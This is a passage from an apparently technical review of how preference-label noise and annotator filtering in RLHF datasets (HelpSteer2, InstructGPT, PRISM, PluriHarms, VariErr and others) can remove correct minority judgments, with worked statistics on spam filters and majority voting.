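DORM's equations allow a weight for every example, but Zhang and colleagues give one weight to each of their five datasets to save computation. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32. The weight of OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations with human ratings, fell from 0.13 to 0.07, and that of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these two datasets are noisy or less reliable. But OffsetBias is meant to counteract common biases in automated judges, so its labels may conflict with the others by design. Lowering the weight of a whole dataset also reduces the influence of every correct label in it.

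The same simplification makes DORM's test with planted errors harder to interpret. DORM beat ordinary training by 2.7 points with no labels flipped and by 3.6 points with 10,000 of 50,000 flipped. If the flips were spread evenly over the datasets, giving each dataset a single weight could not reduce the influence of flipped labels relative to correct ones. The extra 0.9 points may have come from the clean validation data, on which the model also trains directly.

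Driss and colleagues learn a weight for each example, using votes from Arena as training data and a trusted set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons. Their weights cut the loss on held-out comparisons of the same kind by 15 per cent, to 0.578. The best of three methods that keep only the highest-scoring examples reached 0.619. When those methods kept few examples, their selections became skewed towards longer responses, so a filter can introduce the same kind of bias that Min and colleagues used a filter to find. The trusted labels came from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness, which makes the experiment a good model for questions of fact. It does not show whether the public votes that gained weight had been in the minority.

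### People missing from the trusted set

All these methods measure how much a label conflicts with the judgments of the people who wrote or selected the trusted set. They can protect a correct minority if its judgments are better represented in that set than in the training data. They will tend to penalise a minority whose judgments are missing from the set, whether or not its labels are correct.

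*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) gives a simple example in which the training data come from two clusters, each with its own pattern, and the test data come only from the first. The optimal weights are equal for all points in the first cluster and zero for all points in the second, because the second cluster is irrelevant to the test, even though it contains no errors that the method could detect.

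Filtering can also remove more data from some social groups than from others. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) examined tables of personal data, not preference labels. In a German credit dataset, removing the rows that contributed least to a model's performance tended to worsen the ratio of women to men under two of the measures of contribution, while removal under a third generally had smaller effects. The outcome depended on both the measure and how the researchers had prepared the data, so nobody could have predicted it from the method alone.

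Defenders of trusted sets can reply that every filter applies some standard, and that this one is at least explicit. A filter based on agreement applies the majority's standard without anyone writing it down. Fifty or a few hundred trusted comparisons are few enough for a pharmacist to read, for users to criticise and for developers to correct. Developers can also use several standards at once. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) describes a method that weights training data for a reward model against five validation sets, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can change the priority of each set and see what the others lose. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also proves that, if the trusted labels are right and under idealised conditions, weights from bilevel optimisation recover the result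 that DPO would reach with clean labels.

The reply is convincing where the developers know what they want to check. If they worry about doses, they can add comparisons about them and ask a pharmacist to label those comparisons. The reply is less convincing about omissions, because a reviewer who reads a trusted set sees only what is in it. Someone who read the Verbose set one comparison at a time would find sincere preferences for good long answers and might have no reason to object, yet the set reversed the method's results on the planted errors.

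Developers can look for such problems by scoring the training labels against two trusted sets that differ in a known way, such as Concise and Verbose. Labels that look harmful under both are better candidates for deletion. If a label looks harmful under only one set, its score depends on the choice of standard, and a person should read the comparison before anyone removes it.

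## What annotator filters remove from real datasets

Most of the datasets described so far had lost some labels before anyone trained a model on them. Developers choose the annotators, dismiss some of them and often delete the labels that differ most from the rest. They rarely publish what they deleted, so outsiders can seldom check whether a filter removed spam or dissent.

### How developers screen and drop annotators

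The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard tests for annotators: how often they agree with one another and with experts. In several well-known projects, the experts were the developers themselves.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and these replies had to score about 6 out of 7. They named the cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers write that "we are aligning to our preferences".

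Most InstructGPT comparisons have only one label, so a majority vote could not remove dissenting labels. The selection happened at hiring, through a screening test. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, less often than a separate group hired without the test, who agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's by a wide margin. Screening may still have mattered for the sensitive prompts it targeted, which an average over all prompts would not show.

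An earlier OpenAI project suggests that a 75 per cent cut-off can be demanding. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that contractors agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons between summaries. Researchers agreed with each other on only 73 per cent, so a typical pair of them would have missed the cut-off. Taking the most common of three labels raised contractors' agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but leaving out the contractors who agreed least "did not help".

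In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) chose workers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a small number for very poor work but did not filter workers by agreement, and they let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They also left out comparisons where the worker had marked the weakest available preference. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

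Hölder-DPO flagged a quarter of the labels in the Anthropic HH data as wrong. Since the workers had permission to apply their own standards, a label that looks wrong to a later researcher may have followed the instructions exactly. This freedom also had drawbacks. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts, and found that workers often preferred responses containing broken web links.

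NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* documents much heavier filtering. Three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and the developers kept the three annotations in closest agreement. The average of 3.41 annotators per response implies that about one response in five needed the extra ratings. The annotation vendor also removed the work of annotators whom it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. The developers then dropped about 10 per cent of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points.

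Filtering removed about half of all annotations. Keeping three of five ratings on a fifth of the responses removes only about 12 per cent of annotations, so reviewing individual annotations and excluding some annotators entirely probably account for much of the rest.

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the final step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines contributed to the first increase, but selecting the ratings that agree most raises agreement even when the ratings are random. If five people each chose a rating by tossing a coin, at least three ratings would always match, and keeping only those three would produce perfect agreement. The developers acknowledge that differences can come from subjectivity or individual preference, and describe the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing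 noise.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) checked at least 10 per cent of each batch and accepted the batch only if the researchers agreed with 90 per cent of the labels they checked. They did not require full agreement, partly because that might add their own biases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recruited 30 people to answer questions using arguments from language models. The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others, and anyone whose written explanations they rated as poor. The questions had known answers and the two measures ranked people similarly, so low agreement was a reasonable sign of low skill. Low agreement is a much weaker sign of low skill when people are rating tone or offensiveness.

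### What three roles imply for removing a dissenter

Whether a developer may drop an annotator for disagreeing depends on the annotators' role. Coyne calls the three possible roles extension (applying the developers' judgment to new cases), evidence (providing information about facts or a community's views) and authority (speaking for the public).

| Annotators' role | What a contrary label suggests | Removing the dissenter |
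|---|---|---|
| Extension | The annotator misjudged what the developers want | Justified |
| Evidence about facts | Somebody is wrong, possibly the majority | Justified if the annotator lacks the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Distorts the estimate |
| Authority | A representative voted the other way | Weakens the group's claim to decide |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT and the summarisation project as extension, and Anthropic's project as evidence. The clearest example of authority is jury learning, a method that models each annotator separately and in which the user chooses which groups decide and in what proportion.

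A project can also undermine itself by mixing annotators' roles. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's developers looked for people who could recognise speech that different groups find offensive, which the developers may not know themselves, but turned away candidates who disagreed with them too often. Someone who knew that a phrase was insulting in a community the researchers did not belong to would have scored lower for saying so. Coyne attributes some losses of minority views to the same mistake, where developers want to learn what a population prefers but use tools suited to the extension model, such as removing outliers.

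In one of the paper's examples, annotators judge whether a model's statement about a medication dose is correct. Coyne treats their answers as evidence about the facts, because the developers usually know no more about doses than the annotators do. On this view, developers should look for people with medical knowledge, and they shouldn't dismiss the fifth annotator in the fever example just for disagreeing. Coyne accepts agreement as a check on factual labels, although it fails when annotators share a mistake.

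The ratings in *HelpSteer2* are mostly of this factual kind, since helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in the filtered data. Agreement is therefore a defensible test for much of the dataset. But the developers recruited fluent English speakers rather than specialists, and removed prompts with computer code because the annotators lacked programming expertise. *HelpSteer2* describes no similar step for medicine.

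### How MACE, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa score annotators

Researchers can tell whom such filters remove only if someone has already identified the spammers by other means. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and could use only two. For most of the others, nobody had identified spammers or the records had been lost. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets behind the RGPO results, were unusable for this reason.

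The researchers tested three ways to score annotators from their labels alone. Each method ranks the annotators, and the filter removes those ranked lowest.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a relative of the Dawid–Skene model. It assumes that annotator $j$ gives the true answer with probability $\theta_j$, called the annotator's competence, and otherwise "spams" by drawing an answer from a personal distribution $\zeta_j$. The chance that the annotator gives answer $a$ to an item whose true answer is $t$ is therefore

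$$P_j(a \mid t) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\zeta_j(a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=t]$ is 1 if the answer is true and 0 otherwise. The method estimates the true answers, the competences and the spamming habits together.

MACE cannot represent an honest minority opinion. It attributes every answer that differs from the estimated truth to spamming, so someone who sincerely disagrees with that estimate on three items in ten will get a competence of at most about 0.7. MACE can, however, recognise a person who always clicks "safe". If 40 per cent of the items are unsafe, a competence of zero and a habit of answering "safe" explain this person's record perfectly, and no higher competence does.

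CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying two measures of agreement. The first is how similar the annotator's labels are to those of each other annotator, and the second is how similar they are to everyone else's labels combined. Both give less weight to ambiguous items. The first also gives more weight to agreement with annotators who themselves score well, so the method repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Suppose that every item splits 60–40 between two answers. In the first round, an annotator who always sides with the majority scores $0.6 \times 0.83 = 0.50$, and one who always sides with the minority scores $0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$. The second number in each product is the cosine similarity between a single vote and the 60–40 total. Weighting by ambiguity makes no difference here because all items are equally ambiguous.

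Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two people for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each kept the same overall proportions of answers but gave them at random. Fleisig and colleagues score each annotator by their average kappa with all the others.

### Two datasets with known spammers

In DICES-350, 123 annotators each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. The dataset's creators had marked 19 of the annotators as spammers. In the other dataset, 207 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered 16 survey questions about their experience of the work on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them were marked as spammers. Honest answers to such a survey should differ because people have had different experiences.

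A filter that removes nobody is 85 per cent accurate on DICES-350, because it classifies all 104 genuine annotators correctly and misses the 19 spammers. On the survey, it is 81 per cent accurate. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by as much as removing a genuine annotator lowers it, so a filter is more accurate than removing nobody only if most of the people it removes are spammers.

On DICES-350, MACE and kappa met this standard as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators. Accuracy was highest when they removed 2 to 4 per cent, or two to five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the standard. On the survey, no filter did better than removing no one at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed at each cut-off were genuine.

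Heavier filtering also changed the distribution of labels. Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among genuine annotators. On the survey, the two averages stayed close until a filter had removed about 5 per cent of people, then diverged. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth moved the averages away from the genuine ones much faster than the other methods. All three filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers to each item, CrowdTruth most of all.

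The filters failed partly because most spammers had scores and answer patterns within the normal range for genuine annotators. The spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time, so their labels varied less than other annotators' labels. A rule that treats variation as a sign of spam will therefore miss these spammers and remove genuine annotators whose opinions differ from the average.

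To test this explanation, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. When the simulated spammers answered at random, all three filters did better than no filtering on both datasets, and worked best when they removed exactly as many people as there were spammers. When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE identified all of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. A person who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimated truth almost every time, so MACE estimated their competence as high and that of people with their own opinions as lower.

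The failure of kappa is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to the high agreement that a constant, popular answer produces, but kappa subtracts this kind of agreement. An annotator who always answers "safe" has a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary. But if two annotators both always answer "safe", the formula gives 0/0, so the result may depend on how the software scored pairs of simulated spammers.

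Testing a filter on random spam overstates how well it works, much as testing a robust loss on uniformly planted flips does. Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on random noise, which is more like the simulated spammers that all three filters caught than the real ones they missed.

The study is limited to two datasets of ratings, not choices between two responses, on questions where disagreement is normal. The datasets' creators identified spammers with attention checks, metadata and the labels themselves, so some of the 59 may have been genuine. Low agreement was poor evidence of spam beyond the first few people, but the results do not show whether the genuine annotators who were removed were right. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers.

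### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Comparing each annotator with their own earlier answers avoids using the majority as the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, each of which calls for different treatment:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and improve the question.
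- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task. Developers should repair the task or screen for people who misread it.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one. It belongs in the training data, and where such preferences conflict, developers should represent more than one of them.

The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated the same response from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case classified as a constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.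 In one of the artifacts, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's words.

This classification depends on the researchers' view of which topics people can have preferences about. They coded all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a preference that such exchanges might involve. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the counts do not show how common each type is among all annotations.

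Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs. This figure may overstate inconsistency, because the pairs seem to be matched on the prompt alone. There are 43,933 of them in the appendix, compared with 683 in the main analysis, where the responses also had to be similar. PRISM users often rate several models' answers to one prompt, and a person who gives a good answer 90 and a poor one 40 is not being inconsistent.

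PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of prompts, which 100 annotators had rated for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7 per cent of cases, but this figure includes four pairs for which the researchers expected a difference. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

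The best evidence of instability comes from two questions about how to reverse-engineer an app to find security weaknesses. Their average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22 per cent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. A pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems is weaker evidence. One annotator gave the two versions 100 and 0, but the group also rated one version 15 points higher on average, so many people may have seen a real difference between them.

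For the other four pairs, the researchers decided which prompt was worse and counted an annotator as strongly inconsistent if they rated the milder one more than 15 points higher. This happened in 7.9 per cent of cases. The test measures agreement with the researchers, so someone with unusual but stable values would fail it every time. Most readers would accept the researchers' judgments, though, such as that a request for more graphic animal abuse is more harmful.

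### The 13-point gap and the flipped verdicts

The best-known results of the study use another measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the annotator's ratings}}.$$

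A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The 13-point gap in harm ratings described earlier separates the half of annotators with lower ratios, who were stricter, from the half with higher ratios. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it does not measure whether people change their minds. A theme might include a question about reporting animal neglect, a story about a neglected pet and a request for instructions on torturing one. An annotator who rates all three 90 has a ratio of zero. Another who rates them 5, 40 and 95 has a high ratio, even if they would give the same scores again next month. The measure can therefore penalise people for distinguishing between mild and severe cases. It may also produce part of the correlation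 by itself, because someone who rates every prompt in a dangerous theme near 100 has both a high average and little variation within the theme.

The 13-point gap is strong evidence that this filter would remove the more permissive annotators, but weaker evidence that their views are less stable. A developer who applied the filter would get a stricter model and might believe the data had only become cleaner.

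To estimate the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They drew from all annotators, from the half with low ratios and from the half with high ratios. According to the appendix, letting only the low-ratio half vote, as the filter does, changed 17 of the 150 verdicts in PluriHarms, or about 11 per cent. Letting only the high-ratio half vote changed 11 verdicts, and the paper's headline figure of 18.6 per cent appears to add the two counts together.

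Even 11 per cent is a large effect for a safety dataset, but the filter that produced it removes half of the annotators, whereas Fleisig and colleagues found filters most accurate when they removed 2 to 4 per cent. Removing a random half would also flip some close verdicts, and the simulation did not test this for comparison.

Developers could not have identified the inconsistent annotators in advance from demographic traits. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, using 2,216 ratios from 97 people, and found only small effects. The filter is therefore less likely to remove one demographic group much more than another, but it could still remove a viewpoint spread across groups, such as permissiveness about harm.

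In the same model, differences between themes made up about 51 per cent of the variance that the traits did not explain, and differences between annotators made up about 11 per cent. This suggests that removing people is the wrong remedy. Some themes received more varied ratings from everyone, either because people found them confusing or because their prompts ranged from harmless to dangerous. Developers could learn more by reading the prompts in those themes than by ranking the annotators.

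Filtering flipped some verdicts, but there is no outside standard for judging which verdicts were better, and the effect of filtering on reward models is still unknown.

### Agreement with others and consistency with oneself

The two criteria remove different people. The table shows what each would usually do if developers repeated some questions to measure consistency directly.

| Annotator | Agreement with others | Consistency with oneself |
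|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Removed | Removed |
| Always gives the most common answer | Often kept | Kept |
| Holds a steady minority view | Removed | Kept |
| Shares the majority's factual mistake | Kept | Kept |
| Reads the question differently from the others | Often removed | Kept |

A filter based on consistency helps steady dissenters. If the fifth annotator in the fever example objects to the dangerous dose every time, the filter counts the repeated objections in their favour. Developers also need to repeat questions to separate lasting disagreement from chance, as the theory of preference labels showed.

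The spammers whom Fleisig and colleagues could identify gave nearly the same answer to every question, so they would score very well on a consistency test. When annotators choose between two responses, repeating a question with the order swapped exposes people who always click on the left. Test questions with a short correct answer and a long wrong one expose people who always pick the longer response.

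A consistency test also cannot detect when annotators understand the question differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If developers treat the resulting disagreement as a difference in values, they may build personalised models for people who would have agreed under clearer instructions.

Whether an annotator looks like a dissenter can depend on the instructions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed this priority for the final evaluations. A contractor who always favoured the safer of two answers would have looked like a dissenter in the first task and a compliant annotator in the second.

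Interviews with annotators, or statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups, can reveal such conflicts, and changing the task may then be enough. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset about the safety of model responses, reports that the researchers and their 70 annotators disagreed about sensitive subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. The researchers concluded that their criteria for calling an answer harmful were too simple, and after they revised the task, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15 per cent. Dismissing the annotators who disagreed most could also have raised agreement, but their replacements would have had to work with the same unclear criteria.

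## Why annotators disagree and when the minority is right

Careful annotators can disagree because their criteria are unclear or because each person's answers vary by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks their favourite 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choice at the same rate. Two people who had the same favourite and each picked it 80 per cent of the time would also agree 68 per cent of the time, about as often as annotators agreed with one another in the projects described earlier. Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement in such data, although the sample is small and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones.

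### Ten causes of diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* looks for causes of disagreement in the comparisons themselves. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair of responses. For HelpSteer2, the researchers included the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped because of disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs diverged, as mentioned earlier, and so did 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was strongly preferred by at least one annotator.

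The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
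| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Underspecified prompts can have two good answers. When a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, it introduced itself as a server in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. An annotator could reasonably prefer either.

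The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence does not fully support this, because none of the ten categories covers careless clicks. If one response is much longer than the other, the pair fits the verbosity category even if a dissenting annotator never read either response. Three of the researchers also agreed only moderately with one another when they assigned causes to the same pairs.

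The errors class covers pairs with mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant. These pairs make up 14 per cent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Dissenters are most likely to be factually right in this class. The fever question would belong here, although its fluent and clumsy answers also differ in style.

Bradley–Terry reward models did not reliably identify contested pairs. The researchers trained them on each dataset and tested whether a small gap between two scores indicated that people disagreed. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not help. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 even for pairs on which annotators agreed. The model became less certain in general, not specifically on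 the questions that divided people, although in theory training on all labels preserves the minority's share on each question. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each response did better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

Language models that judge other models' answers have a similar problem. The judge in the study declared a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73 per cent of those with high agreement. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. A judge with this preference could have inflated Fujisawa and colleagues' win rates on the filtered Anthropic HH data.

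### Labels that annotators later withdrew

Asking annotators to reconsider their own labels gives more direct evidence of error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, using more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanations for it.

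One pair consisted of a text about newspaper inserts that might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the claim that they can cost as much as five dollars. Two annotators answered that the claim neither followed from the text nor contradicted it, because the text gave no maximum price. A third saw a contradiction and a fourth thought the claim followed, but both later withdrew their labels.

Annotators withdrew 129 of the dataset's 878 distinct labels, or 15 per cent. If every sentence pair has at least one valid label, setting one aside for each pair leaves 378 additional labels. Annotators kept about two thirds of these, so legitimate variation was about twice as common as error among them. The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so these shares do not apply to ordinary data.

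The error rate also depends on who decides which labels are errors. When the other three annotators judged each explanation, they rejected 27 per cent of the labels, including many that the original annotator still defended. Neither figure measures correctness, because annotators can stand by their mistakes, and a lone annotator who was right may give in after reading three confident explanations for the wrong answer.

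The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find the withdrawn labels. For each method, the table shows how many of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious had been withdrawn.

| Basis for suspicion | Withdrawn labels among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 15 |
| Low probability under a trained model | 24 |
| Few votes among 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Few votes among the four annotators | 42 |
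| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgments | 47 |

Redescending losses downweight labels that have low probability under a trained model. Here, of the 100 labels that this signal ranked as most suspicious, 76 still had an annotator who defended them. Even among the labels with the least support from 100 crowdworkers, annotators stood by 65. Current models may do better than GPT-4, which is long outdated, but GPT-4 also had the written explanations, which preference datasets often lack.

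Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that a few trained annotators detect errors better than a large crowd. Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers define an error. A label that all four annotators gave counts as an error only if all four withdraw it, so the number of annotators who gave a label helps predict whether it counts as an error, even if they have no special skill.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small models with and without the withdrawn labels and compared their predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers on other sentence pairs. Both models matched the crowd less well when trained without these labels. The crowd may make some of the mistakes in those labels, in which case a model that learns them will match it better. The researchers also gave equal probability to each remaining label, so removing one made the training data more one-sided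 than the crowd's votes.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyze the same dataset in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and conclude that disagreement reflects stable differences between annotators more than difficult items. Their results are mixed. In their ideal case of individual interpretation, who wrote a label and how particular pairs of annotators judge each other should account for far more variation than the items do. The estimates were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. Only differences in how strictly people judged accounted for more variation than items, at 1.16, and that estimate comes from four people. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

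The researchers also found that labels on items they classed as ambiguous had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but annotators had about a third lower odds of rejecting their own labels on those items. Annotators therefore dissented often on ambiguous items and were comparatively likely to stand by their labels. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the same annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

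### Cancerous cells that most raters missed

To find out who was right, researchers need questions with answers they can check. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used images of white blood cells that specialists had classified as cancerous or not. In one experiment, students knew that only a tenth of the cells were cancerous. On average, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students missed more.

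More votes made the result worse because the average student was wrong more often than right about these cells. If voters err independently and each is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. At 51.1 per cent misses the effect is small, since a majority of seven would miss about 52.4 per cent, but it would grow if a bias made individuals less accurate. The students shared such a bias, because people who expect few cancerous cells become less willing to report one.

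A field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images, shows how often dissenters are right. The images to be labelled included 150 of cancerous cells and 600 of healthy ones. When participants answered yes or no and cancer was as rare in the feedback images as in this set, individuals missed 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 per cent of the healthy ones. Majority votes among groups of nine missed 28 per cent of the cancerous cells, or 42 of the 150.

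These figures put a limit on how many dissenting votes for cancer were correct:

- On each of the 42 missed cells, at most four of the nine votes were for cancer. This gives at most 168 correct dissenting votes.
- On the 600 healthy cells, the individual error rate implies at least 540 votes for cancer. The majority wrongly flagged no more than about 3 per cent of these cells, so at least 378 of the votes were dissenting and wrong.

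At most about three in ten dissenting votes for cancer were correct. Filtering out all of them would remove mostly errors, but also every correct vote on the 42 cancerous cells that the majority missed. Neural networks trained on the majority labels missed 24 per cent of the cancerous cells, so most of the majority's failure to detect cancer carried over to the models.

The size of the minority also matters. Some participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's answers using images with known labels. In one example dataset, about three quarters of the cells with an average probability between 29 and 43 per cent were cancerous, but a 50 per cent cut-off would have classified them all as healthy. When the researchers also used those images to adjust the group's averages, misses fell to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about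 3 per cent.

If dangerous doses are rare in preference data, annotators may miss them for the same reason. In the field experiment, showing more cancerous cells in the feedback images reduced misses but increased false alarms. Developers could similarly include more dangerous answers in the test questions they use to give annotators feedback.

### Experts and people with better tools

An annotator's experience can matter more than the number of annotators who agree. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), annotators judged whether a person or a language model had written a text, and the researchers knew the answer. Four people who had little experience with language models, or did not use them for writing, labelled 56.7 per cent of the AI-generated texts and 52.5 per cent of the human ones as AI-generated, little better than guessing. Five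 people who often used these models for writing were very reliable. The inexperienced annotators tended to treat any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused.

The two groups did not vote together, but their results suggest what would happen if they did. Suppose four annotators with the novices' average accuracy, about 52 per cent, join one expert who is always right. If the four err independently, the majority wrongly outvotes the expert 28 per cent of the time. If they share a belief about fancy words, the majority would be wrong more often on texts where that belief misleads them.

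Better tools can have a similar effect to experience. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, compares several ways of labelling preference pairs with a reference set of human labels. People without help from language models matched the reference labels on 81 per cent of objective pairs, which mostly involved information, mathematics, code or specialist knowledge, and 76 per cent of subjective ones. A language model guided by human curation matched 87 and 77 per cent, so it improved mainly on objective pairs. Adding relevant examples raised the figures to 93 and 84 per cent. On subjective pairs, however, a higher match means closer agreement with the people who gave the reference labels, whose taste is not necessarily better than anyone else's.

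Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. At these rates, an expert's objection is right about a third of the time if one rating in ten is wrong, and about four times in five if half are wrong. How much to trust a dissenting expert therefore depends on how common errors are in the material, as well as on the expert's skill.

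Discussion can help when experts disagree. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* found that two panels of radiologists often reached different majority verdicts on chest X-rays, and that discussion usually resolved disagreements within two rounds. Some disagreements arose because a reader had missed something, such as a subtle fracture that only one colleague saw. Others concerned the threshold for reporting a finding. A second look at the image can settle whether there is a fracture, but a threshold also depends on how the readers weigh missed findings against false alarms. Discussion can also lead readers to agree on a wrong answer, since a confident reader may persuade the others.

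### Ratings by the group that a statement targets

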